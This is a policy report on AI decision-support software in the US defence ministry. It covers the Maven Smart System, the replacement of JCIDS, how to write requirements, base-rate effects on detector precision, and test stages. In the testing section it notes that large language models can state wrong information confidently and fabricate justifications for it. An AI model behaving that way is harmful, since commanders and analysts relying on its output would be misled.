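# AI decision support in defence ministries: requirements, budgets and the risk of over-trusting automated judgement

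## What military decision support is and who uses it

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse information or recommend options to a person who makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to find vehicles in satellite images, prioritise possible targets, compare plans and track fuel and ammunition. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that the software company Palantir builds for the US military. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using it. A person still formally makes the decision, but their ability to tell good advice from bad depends on the software, the pressure of the moment and the defence ministry's earlier choices about what the system had to do, how to test it and how much to spend.

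The first computer systems for supporting military decisions date to the 1970s, when developers wrote the rules by hand, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). A rule-based program always gives the same output for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Machine learning replaces many such rules with patterns that the software extracts from large sets of examples. This lets a computer search drone video or intercepted messages, but makes it much harder for a user to follow how the input leads to the output.

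### Advice and weapons

Decision support differs from an autonomous weapon in who chooses the target. A decision-support system puts an entry on a list or a box on a map, and a person may or may not act on it. Directive 3000.09 sets the rule for autonomous weapons in the US Defense Department (the administration calls it the Department of War, though its legal name is unchanged). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once active, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator may still watch the weapon and may be able to stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need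 an Overhaul* says the line between the two kinds of weapon "turns on target judgment".

The difference between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons matters most when the software is wrong. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safety then depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the output.

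Some equipment does not always fall on the same side of the line. The Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend on settings, rules of engagement and command arrangements as much as on the hardware. Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the word "support" because it is widely used, but they warn that it implies the software helps its user, when in some cases it may weaken the human role.

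### What the software does, and for whom

An object detector, a target list and a supply forecast fail in different ways, and Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one often does not apply to another. It therefore helps to consider each function separately.

Merging data means combining satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, often in incompatible formats, into one picture. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 sources in 2024, according to reporting cited in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Object detection marks vehicles, people or buildings in images and video. Other functions use those results to rank targets and generate courses of action, which pair a target with an aircraft or gun and a munition.

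*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, uses an invented case to show how these functions blend into one another. Analysts ask a system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by people living nearby, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one target and asks for ways to strike it. On learning that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already overhead. The only munition available has a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the chance of the target escaping against the added risk to civilians. They make that decision themselves, but the software sorted the evidence and ranked the targets before either of them looked.

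Military decision support also covers supply and administration. US Indo-Pacific Command is working on a tool to support decisions about sustainment, or keeping forces supplied. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's AI chief, has described plans to bring force readiness, supply chain and budget data into Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. One reason was that the war with Iran showed there was no good way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

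Some of these outputs are easier to check than others. A tester can run a detector on images whose contents are known and count the mistakes, but a plan of attack has no known correct answer to compare it with. In an April 2025 report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. No system can remove the uncertainty from questions such as what the enemy will do next.

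People at every level use decision support systems. Analysts check the labels on images, targeting officers compare ways to strike, and commanders approve or refuse. CSET finds commanders especially interested in using them at the operational level of war, where a headquarters must combine a lot of information quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a congressional subcommittee that Maven gives a shared view to everyone from the operator in the field to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president. (The department has since renamed his office from the Chief Digital and AI Office to the Super Intelligence Office, Newsroom America reported in November 2026.) However, Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that using AI to help set the overall goals of a targeting campaign was still more an aspiration than a practice.

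### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 with drone video. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts that Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to bring AI into military operations and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. Intelligence analysts then commonly spent sixteen-hour days watching video feeds for small signs of a threat, and some footage was never watched. The team thought a model could scan the feeds and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that after a week of combat trials, the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy.

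Detection was only part of the problem. According to Stanley, even the best vision models were of little use to analysts who still had to switch between eight disconnected screens and share results in PowerPoint slides. Cukor later estimated that people had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. So the team sent engineers to sit with military users and study how they worked. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. "Project Maven" still refers to the wider programme, including the detection models, while the Maven Smart System is the platform on which users see and act on the results.

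Maven's users see a map. Computer-vision models search live satellite or drone feeds and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and a person reviews the label. In the department's public demonstrations, the user selects a detected target and the software lists nearby aircraft and other weapons, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. A recommendation algorithm can also rank them. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the effect through the same sensors, all within the platform. In practice, the request also goes up the chain of command for approval, which Maven handles too. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask questions about the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. The display depends on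 the user's role and security clearance.

Stanley put the number of older systems that Maven replaced at "eight or nine" in March 2026 and at "six, eight, ten" on another occasion. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, names one of them, the Command Post Computing Environment, whose tasks Maven is meant to automate. In Europe, a version of Maven is replacing the American command's old common operations picture, a shared map of the situation.

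The number of Maven users has grown fast. CSIS puts it above 20,000 in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave figures of about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran and said the department was extending the system to all commands and to the National Guard Bureau. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands and organisations in October. Some of the use is routine. For example, the Kentucky National Guard describes an artillery brigade in the Middle East that uses Maven daily to scan for enemy systems.

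A head count is a weak measure of use because it counts an officer who works in Maven all day the same as one who opens it once a month. Sources quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned in August that the department had disclosed little evidence that the system was moving beyond fragmented deployments.

### Twenty people and two thousand

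The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco, writing for CSET in August 2024, says the corps's targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the Iraq war that began in 2003. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. CSIS calls this comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's effect on productivity.

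The study draws on interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and a visit to one development exercise. It examines how soldiers and companies managed to build the system, and gives no error rates. "Performance" here seems to mean efficiency, which is how the corps' commander judged progress. Efficiency does not measure how often the cell chose a wrong target or missed a real one, and exercises that fire at practice targets cannot show how many civilians a mistake would have killed. The figure of 20 counts only the cell, not the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers at the exercises. The comparison is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but not evidence for or against its accuracy.

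The available accuracy figures are old and partial. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a second-hand summary of press reporting, says that in early tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps' human analysts. Maven's training data leaned towards deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that at a 2024 conference the corps' General Cogbill gave the system a "C" and warned that AI could lead its users to wrong conclusions. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since Probasco's assessment, which is very likely true, but it gives no error rates to show by how much.

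Faster targeting leaves less time for each decision. Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If a cell of 20 people split that work evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Over-trust, under-trust and calibrated reliance

A person with 72 seconds can't check everything and must take some things on trust. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst might approve a target that the software has mislabelled, or overlook a missile launcher because the software didn't draw a yellow box around it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider the risk greatest when the pace is fast and the system combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation.

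Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject automated advice that is better than their own judgement. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps were sceptical at first that AI could help artillery, and one said it did not work. This was algorithm aversion only if the algorithms' advice was better than the soldiers' own judgement at the time.

Calibrated reliance means trusting a system as much as its measured accuracy in the current situation justifies. The same corps later came closer to this when operators noticed an algorithm losing accuracy and switched it off. They had to notice the decline first, and they could not have predicted the algorithm's accuracy in a forest from a score measured on desert imagery.

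### The management cycle in a defence ministry

Arranging that measurement, paying for it and acting on the result are part of a ministry's ordinary work. Strategic management in a defence ministry is a cycle that turns political aims into forces that can carry them out. A strategy sets out what the armed forces must be able to do. Planners compare that with what the forces can do now, and anything a mission needs that they cannot do is a capability gap. A requirement is an approved statement of what a new capability must achieve to close the gap. To buy the new system, officials choose a supplier and agree a contract. The budget provides the money, for purposes that the legislature has approved. Units then use the system in training and operations. A review compares the results with the original aims, and its findings should shape the next strategy.

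Maven has been through most of these steps, though not in that order. It started with a gap, the unwatched video. The 18th Airborne Corps then developed and tested it in 90-day rounds, largely under research contracts, setting goals for each round instead of fixed requirements. The department's AI Acceleration Strategy followed in January 2026, when Maven already had some 50,000 users. The order to make Maven a programme of record, with its own approved place in the multi-year budget, came that March. The 2027 budget request includes money for it. Review has been the least thorough step. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the wider effort, which includes Maven, to connect sensors and commanders across the services. It found that the department still had no framework to guide that effort and was not tracking progress towards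 concrete goals.

This order let soldiers try the software early and let the developers change direction when something failed. But it also means that a system can reach tens of thousands of people before anyone has had to write requirements, binding on the supplier, for how accurate it must be and with which users.

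## From capability gap to approved requirement

In the United States, the Army, Navy, Air Force and other services write most requirements, and they recruit, train and equip forces. Combatant commands, such as Central Command, then lead those forces in operations, usually with several services working together. A service can therefore approve a system that suits its own units but cannot exchange data with other services' systems. For more than two decades the Defense Department tried to prevent this with a central review, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). In August 2025 it abolished JCIDS and made the services responsible for their own requirements.

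### What JCIDS did and why it ended

JCIDS was the department's primary process for determining which weapon systems it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The department used it to assess what the services could do together, then identify, approve and rank the gaps. A service that saw a gap described it in an Initial Capabilities Document, which went to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chairs the council, and the vice chief of each service sits on it. If the council accepted the need, it "validated" the document.

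By the Joint Staff's figures, this was supposed to take 40 to 100 days but took about 300. Bill Greenwalt's *JCIDS is dead. Thank God. Here's what comes next* gives a figure of 800 days for a single document. Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, is a longstanding critic of the system. His figure probably covers more of the process than the Joint Staff's, since he describes the services writing a document and the council approving it a couple of years later.

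How much the delay mattered depended on what the service wanted to buy. The Government Accountability Office calculates in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (December 2026) that a new weapon system takes an average of 12 years to reach the troops. A 300-day review would be about 7 per cent of that. For software, the share is much larger. In 300 days, the 18th Airborne Corps could have finished three of its 90-day rounds of Maven development.

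Greenwalt thinks the delay did less damage than the separation of needs from money. The council could validate a document and nothing would follow, while the budget kept paying for older programmes. According to *Modernizing Defense Requirements for the 21st Century*, a commentary on the reform, staffs also had to collect certifications that the written policy barely described. They often learned of a certification only when they circulated the document for comment.

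JCIDS also probably did little to make the services work together. The same commentary notes that the services went on generating most of the requirements, although the department had created JCIDS mainly to fix problems with joint development. It cites the Aldridge Study, an earlier review of defence planning, which found that services rejected alternatives that belonged to another service or lay outside their own expertise. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said of the council and its staff, "They never met a military service requirement they didn't like" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform*).

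By mid-2025 an executive order had told the department to review JCIDS, and the armed services committees of both chambers of Congress had drafted their own replacements. The House committee hoped to cut the time for a requirement from 800 days to about five months. The Senate committee wanted to end the council's power to approve requirements. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, acted first, with a memo of 20 August 2025. An official version dated 7 November, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), orders the council to stop validating the services' documents as far as the law permits. It also gives the Joint Staff 120 days to withdraw the JCIDS instructions and manuals.

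### How the new process works

The Joint Force Requirements Process replaces JCIDS, and its current manual dates from 5 August 2026. The Joint Staff's target is now 55 business days, or about 77 calendar days. If the JCIDS limits were in calendar days, the new target falls within the range JCIDS already set. JCIDS took at least three times as long as its limits allowed, so any improvement depends on whether officials meet the new target. There are no figures yet for how long the new process takes in practice.

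The requirements process starts each year when the Joint Requirements Oversight Council ranks Joint Operational Problems, which are challenges that the services share. (The 2025 memo called them Key Operational Problems.) The council takes them from the National Defense Strategy, the Joint Warfighting Concept (which describes how the services would fight together) and similar guidance. The ranked list includes the capability gaps behind each problem and the analysis that supports the ranking. Each entry is supposed to describe something the forces have to achieve rather than a system they want.

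The problems at the top of the list go to a new office, the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, run by the undersecretary for research and engineering. Mission engineering means breaking a mission into steps and working out which combinations of people, equipment and procedures could carry them out. The office gives companies a version of each problem that they are allowed to see. It then organises experiments with equipment from industry and the services, and looks for ways to connect the services' existing systems. The memo also allows for remedies other than equipment. The office produces an analysis of each problem, the results of the experiments and a recommendation on which parts of a solution should be funded, but it does not decide what to buy.

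The Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board decides on funding. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair it and can add topics that the council did not rank highly. In each budget cycle the board can recommend starting, changing or ending programmes, and can steer money from a reserve fund, the Joint Acceleration Reserve, towards a solution. It issues its decisions as programming guidance, which tells the services what to include in their budget plans. These decisions go into the budget without another review unless the deputy secretary, who keeps the legal authority over resources, directs otherwise. This link to funding is the main difference from JCIDS, under which approval of a need did not provide any money.

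Each service approves its own requirements in a document it signs, and it does not need a place on the joint list to do so. The U.S. Air Force, for example, has its own replacement for JCIDS. Its *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) sets up a new governance structure that brings together the officials responsible for requirements, acquisition and money. The guidance applies until the Air Force finishes rewriting its permanent policy and guidebooks.

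The service approves requirements, with one exception. Under the memo's interim rules, a document becomes a "joint performance requirement" if the vice chairman signs a memorandum that gives the legal basis and explains why the designation is necessary. The Joint Staff then has 15 days to settle the document, with a single round of comments. It returns all other documents to the service without action.

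For most requirements, joint review comes after approval. The services send their approved requirements and programme data to the Joint Staff, the acquisition office and the department's cost assessment office. The Joint Staff still has a legal duty to assess whether the forces have the joint capabilities they need. If a service's requirement causes problems for the other services, the alignment board can single it out for change or termination, but only "by exception". By that point the service may already have chosen a supplier.

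Combatant commands still have an urgent route for needs that cannot wait for the yearly list. A command submits a Joint Urgent Operational Need for an operation already under way, or a Joint Emergent Operational Need for one it expects soon. The Joint Staff receives and prioritises these requests, working with the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, an office that helps to find and supply a solution. Hegseth and Feinberg ordered that this route be simplified too, and invited the acquisition office to propose extra powers or money for it.

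### An invented example: six hours to merge sensor reports

This example and its numbers are invented. A regional command's headquarters receives reports from satellites, drones, ships and ground radars that belong to three services. Its staff need six hours to merge the reports into one picture. The command most wants to find mobile missile launchers, which usually stay in one place for about two hours.

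A capability gap is better stated as a problem than as a missing product. An officer who has just seen a software demonstration might write that the command "lacks an AI data-fusion platform". A better statement would be that the command cannot produce a single picture of the mobile launchers in its area before they move, because merging the reports takes six hours and the launchers stay in place for two. The staff decide that they need the picture within 90 minutes, which leaves the commander half an hour to act.

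They then find out where the six hours go. The reports sit in other headquarters for an hour and a half until someone gives permission to share them. Another hour passes because the staff merge reports at set times instead of continuously. Analysts spend two hours retyping reports from incompatible formats, and an hour working out which reports describe the same vehicle. A senior analyst spends the last half hour checking the picture.

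Some of the gap can be closed without software. A change of doctrine could give the other headquarters standing permission to share certain kinds of report. A change of organisation could put the three services' analysts in one cell that merges reports as they arrive. Training could teach units to report in a common format, and a staffing change could add two analysts to the night shift. The command tries all four in an exercise and cuts the time to three hours.

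| Stage | Minutes now | After non-software changes | With software as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for permission to share | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Waiting for the next merge | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Converting formats | 120 | 75 | 10 |
| Matching reports of the same vehicle | 60 | 45 | 20 |
| Checking the picture | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 360 | 180 | 90 |

Three hours is still too long, so there is a case for software, but it is now much narrower. Two-thirds of the remaining time goes on converting formats and matching reports, and the software has to cut those two tasks from two hours to 30 minutes. If the command had bought the software and reorganised at the same time, it might have credited the software with saving four and a half hours, when the software would have accounted for only an hour and a half.

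The requirement could then read: "The headquarters must be able to merge reports from every sensor assigned to it, whichever service owns the sensor, into one picture of mobile launchers within 90 minutes of receiving them. Staff must be able to trace each entry to the original reports and correct it. The process must leave at least 30 minutes for a person to check the picture." The requirement would also need measurable limits on wrong and missing entries.

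The sentence about checking is there because, without it, a supplier whose software was too slow could still meet the 90-minute target if the command cut the time for checking. The staff would then get the picture sooner but have less chance of noticing its mistakes, and automation bias is most likely in those conditions.

The command cannot approve this requirement and buy the software on its own, so it can try to get the problem onto the joint list, submit it as an urgent need or persuade one of the services to take it up. The joint list has an advantage because the mission engineering office could test the new procedures and several companies' software in the same set of experiments. A service acting alone would have less reason to care about the other two services' sensors.

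### What faster approval may cost

Few people defended JCIDS when it ended, but some worried about losing the joint check. A senior service official told Breaking Defense the memo removed a gate, and "that gate was an important one for rigor" because the council let the joint force see what each service was building. The official said, for example, that if the Army buys small drones for the Pacific, they may be of little use to commanders there, who have to operate across vast distances.

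Software that merges data is more exposed to this problem than most equipment. An Army lorry works whatever the Navy buys, but a system for merging sensor reports depends on the reports it can read. Suppose that in the invented example the Air Force and the Navy each approve a requirement for their own sensors. Both could meet the 90-minute target, but the command's staff would still have to merge the two pictures by hand.

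The reformers reply that the old gate rarely stopped anything, as Kendall's remark suggests. Eric Felt, a former Air Force space acquisition official, also told Breaking Defense that the most successful recent programmes had all been exempt from JCIDS in one way or another. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaders may have exempted the programmes they cared about most, and those would probably have done better under any process. The Aldridge finding is stronger evidence because it concerns the problem JCIDS was meant to fix. But it also counts against leaving requirements to the services, since they turned down each other's solutions.

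Greenwalt expects money to succeed where validation failed. He sums up the offer to the services and industry as "Solve this joint problem and the money is yours." That seems a stronger incentive than a signature on a document, but it only works for problems near the top of the list. If a service writes a requirement for a planning tool and it never gets onto the list, no one outside the service has to look at it until after approval.

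It is also unclear how much say the combatant commands have. Greenwalt himself warned in 2025 that the mission engineering office sat too deep in the Pentagon's acquisition bureaucracy and could lose touch with them. More than a year later, *Accelerating the Fielding of Capabilities for Combatant Commands* (Guerrero-Cordero, Obergfell and Tran, 2026), a paper for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, argued that commands still depended on other people's processes, even for Joint Operational Problems. According to the paper, the result is often a solution that suits one service, with joint integration as an afterthought. It proposes putting a combatant commander in charge of each funded problem, with the power to reorder priorities and direct money towards making systems work together. This would give the decision to the people who have to use the result, though a commander may favour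 what one region needs soon over what the whole force needs later.

Officials may also write a requirement around a product that is already on sale. The Office of the Secretary of War tells the services to talk to industry earlier and to make room for "buy-before-build" approaches. This has advantages for software, because people often don't know what they want from a program until they have used one, and staff who write a requirement without seeing any products may ask for something no one can build. But once officials have seen a product they like, they can easily mistake its features for their needs. In the example, they might ask for a map that draws boxes around vehicles and a chat window that answers questions. Perhaps only one company could supply that, and the system might still take three hours to produce the picture.

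The reformers propose showing companies the problem instead of a specification and letting them compete in experiments. Greenwalt expects this to help smaller companies that cannot afford lobbyists. It should, if the competitors start on reasonably equal terms. They may not when one competitor is a platform like Maven, which already has more than 100,000 users and connections to many data sources. Reducing one of the two risks can also increase the other. The simplest way to make the services' systems work together is to require every service to use the same platform, which writes an existing product into the requirement.

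Much depends on how the services use their new freedom, and the early evidence is mixed. GAO compared their reform plans with how leading companies develop new products. The plans let the people affected contribute to decisions. But they did not fully adopt iterative development, in which users try an early version and the developers revise it, and they did not give portfolio managers, who oversee groups of related programmes, enough power to make trade-offs. GAO attributed this partly to hesitancy within the services and partly to the difficulty of coordinating requirements, money and acquisition after years of running them separately. This is a serious weakness for AI software, because a trial will often show that the original requirement was slightly wrong. If the merging software in the example needed 30 minutes instead of 20 to match reports of the same vehicle reliably, someone would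 need the authority to accept a picture in 100 minutes. Otherwise the programme would either miss its requirement or meet it with a less accurate picture.

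## Specifying and testing a decision-support system

A fixed specification suits AI software badly, because a test result may not carry over to a new place, a later version or a different user. By contrast, a lorry that meets its required load, range and fuel consumption on a test track will probably come close to those figures on other roads, in a year's time and with any trained driver.

The place matters because a model learns from examples and can fail on inputs unlike them, as Maven's detectors did outside the desert. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because there are too many possible inputs and a small change in one can cause a large change in the output. The errors also don't follow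 the bell curve that much of ordinary statistics assumes. Extreme errors are not unusual, especially on inputs far from the training examples, so a system that performs well on average can still fail badly in some cases.

The version matters because suppliers replace models within months. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) quotes a rule from Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy that the US Department of Defense must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. A specification that took a year to approve could describe software several versions old. Retraining can also change the result, because several training runs on the same data may produce different models, as the department's manual on operational tests of AI notes (*DoD Manual 5000.101*, 2024).

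Decision-support software has its effect through the person using it, so CSET recommends evaluating the person and the software as a single system. Two headquarters could run identical software and get different results because one gives its analysts 30 minutes to check its output and the other gives them five.

### What a requirement should state

The Department of Defense guidebook treats AI as a design choice that should not itself be a requirement. The invented requirement for tracking missile launchers follows this advice. It specifies one picture within 90 minutes, which a supplier could in principle provide without AI. If the supplier does use AI, the requirement needs more detail. The table continues the example, again with invented figures.

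| What to state | Example for the launcher picture |
|---|---|
| Decision supported | Where the commander sends aircraft in the next half hour |
| Operating conditions | Terrain, weather, sensors, and the expected share of launchers among the vehicles reported |
| Error rates by type | Finds at least 90 per cent of launchers; at least 70 per cent of entries are real launchers when launchers are 2 per cent of vehicles |
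| How confidence appears | Of the entries marked "80 per cent", between 75 and 85 per cent prove correct |
| Data sources and age | Each entry shows its sources and the time of the last sighting; sightings over two hours old carry a warning |
| Behaviour outside tested conditions | The software warns the user and stops ranking entries |
| Logs | Inputs, model version, output and the user's response |
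| Updates | Each new version passes the same tests before use, and the unit can return to the old one |
| User and system together | Analysts with 30 minutes to check make fewer errors than the same analysts without the software |

A specification starts with the decision the system will support, because that decision determines which errors matter. "AI for targeting" is too broad to test, and Wood and colleagues urge officials to name the exact system and its use. A commander with half an hour to act may accept some false entries in return for missing fewer launchers. An officer who uses the same picture to compile a list of targets for immediate attack should accept far fewer false entries.

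A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the software is right. Testers can check this by counting how many of the entries marked "80 per cent" were correct. Text from a large language model is harder to check in this way. CSET warns that these models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. Because confident wording does not measure accuracy, the requirement should specify how the software must calculate any confidence it displays.

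Logs should record both what the software recommended and what the user did. Otherwise investigators can't tell whether a bad entry survived because the software gave no warning or because an analyst ignored one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose acquisition standards that could go further by requiring a readable and faithful record of the system's reasoning and a declaration of where its outputs can't be interpreted.

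Measuring all of this costs money. The Department of Defense guidebook asks testers to check that a requirement is affordable to test, as well as testable in principle. It also calls for officials to make trade-offs as they learn how the system performs, accepting a shortfall on one measure for a better result on another if the mission still succeeds. The launcher programme would need that authority to accept a picture in 100 minutes.

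### Why "95 per cent accurate" is an inadequate requirement

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 objects, of which 200 are real targets. It has 95 per cent sensitivity, meaning it flags 95 per cent of real targets, and 95 per cent specificity, meaning it ignores 95 per cent of everything else.

The detector flags 190 of the 200 targets and misses 10. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 9,800 objects, which is 490 false alerts. The share of its alerts that are right is therefore

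190 / (190 + 490) = 0.28

or about 28 per cent. Yet the detector has classified 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so a supplier could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate. The gap comes from the base rate, the share of real targets among the objects screened. Non-targets outnumber targets by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more alerts than the targets do.

The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

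| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 200 | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 20 | 19 | 499 | 4% |

Testers need plenty of targets to measure how many the detector finds. If targets make up a fifth of the test set, 83 per cent of alerts will be right. A unit using the same detector in a region where targets are much rarer might find that only one alert in 27 is right.

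A useless detector can still have high accuracy. One that never raised an alert would be right about 9,800 of the 10,000 objects, or 98 per cent. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be "99.99999 percent accurate but useless for its intended purpose". It recommends also measuring precision, the share of alerts that are right (28 per cent here), and recall, another name for sensitivity. A requirement needs to state a figure for each, along with the base rate at which the precision must hold.

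Developers can usually improve sensitivity at the expense of specificity, or the reverse, by changing the model's alert threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts sensitivity to 80 per cent and raises specificity to 99.5 per cent. The detector finds 160 targets and raises 49 false alerts, so 77 per cent of its alerts are right, but it misses 40 targets instead of 10. Some developers combine precision and recall in a single score, such as the F1 score, which gives them equal weight. The guidebook warns that for most real missions, decision-makers would prefer one of two models with the same score.

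High specificity also takes many trials to prove. For nine in ten alerts to be right while the detector still finds 190 targets, it could raise no more than 21 false alerts among the 9,800 other objects, which requires a specificity of about 99.8 per cent. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. To show a false-alert rate below 0.2 per cent, testers would have to run the detector on about 1,500 non-targets without a single false alert. They would need to repeat this for each important kind of terrain and weather, and repeated photographs of the same place would not count as independent trials.

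The people who review the alerts also affect what share of those reaching the commander are real. At the rate of 1,000 decisions an hour that the Army hopes for, a cell would take 41 minutes to review 680 alerts. Suppose the reviewers wrongly dismiss 10 per cent of the real targets and correctly dismiss 80 per cent of the false alerts. They pass on 171 real targets and 98 false alerts, so 64 per cent of the alerts that reach the commander are real. If they are rushed and dismiss only 40 per cent of the false alerts, 294 remain and the share falls to 37 per cent. The detector is the same in both cases, so a requirement that covered only the detector would not distinguish between them.

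### Testing in stages

Defence ministries usually separate developmental testing from operational testing. In the United States, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), contractors and the government use developmental tests to find faults in a design. The government then runs operational tests to see whether the system works in realistic conditions. For AI, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing from CDAO (now the Super Intelligence Office), divides the work into tests of the model, its integration into a system, its effect on users, and whole missions against realistic adversaries.

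Testing the model depends on keeping some data from its developers, who could otherwise tune the model to the test, even unintentionally. Under the Department of Defense manual, developers train the model on one set of examples, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers so that both can measure the model in the same way. The testers also hold an independent set, which the developers never see and which shares no examples with the others. This set should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

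The training data needs checking too. The guidebook gives the example of "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training set had too many pictures of giraffes. A detector trained mainly on pictures of missile launchers could similarly mistake lorries for launchers. Some suppliers' systems do not let the government query the model separately, so testers have to probe the complete system for the weaknesses typical of machine learning, which makes the cause of an error harder to find.

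Testers next run the model in the complete system, with real data feeds, delays and incompatible formats. Under the Department of Defense manual, they should consider whether compressing or converting the model for different hardware has changed its behaviour. In the launcher example, software that matched reports perfectly could still produce a useless picture if the drone reports reached it an hour late.

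Testers then need to bring in users. The manual requires them to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. The guidebook adds that testers need to measure teams under high workload or stress. A good test would give trained staff the same cases with and without the software, at a normal pace and at a wartime pace, and plant some wrong advice in the software's output. Testers could then count how many planted errors the staff accepted, which would show automation bias, and how much good advice they rejected, which would show algorithm aversion. Testers need the cases without software to tell whether it helped.

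Testing continues after the system enters service, since the enemy, the sensors and the landscape all change. Under the manual, the programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests, and test organisations should support automatic alerts, timely detection of changes in the data, and a return to an earlier version. Monitoring is harder than testing because nobody knows the right answer for most objects the system sees in service. A unit soon learns about a false alert if it sends a drone to look, but it may never learn about a launcher the software missed. To estimate how many the software is missing, the unit has to check a random sample of the objects that raised no alert, which takes analysts away from other work.

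### American rules and the capacity to apply them

On paper, these rules are fairly thorough for object detectors. They are much weaker for large language models. The December 2024 manual does not apply to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and the department said it would update the manual once test procedures matured. The February 2025 guidebook likewise leaves generative AI to later editions. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records no newer guide to testing AI between that month and April 2026. Maven's users can already question its data through a language model. The general rules on operational testing still apply, but testers have no detailed procedure from the department for the part of the system most likely to give a fluent wrong answer. (The 2026 defence authorisation act orders a new team to write standards for assessing AI models.)

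The services also disagree about what counts as enough evidence. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, points out that each sets its own rules on sample sizes, statistical methods and tests against deliberate attack. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would have to start again and would have no obligation to read the Air Force's results. Some new testing would be necessary because the equipment is different, but with a common standard testers could tell how much.

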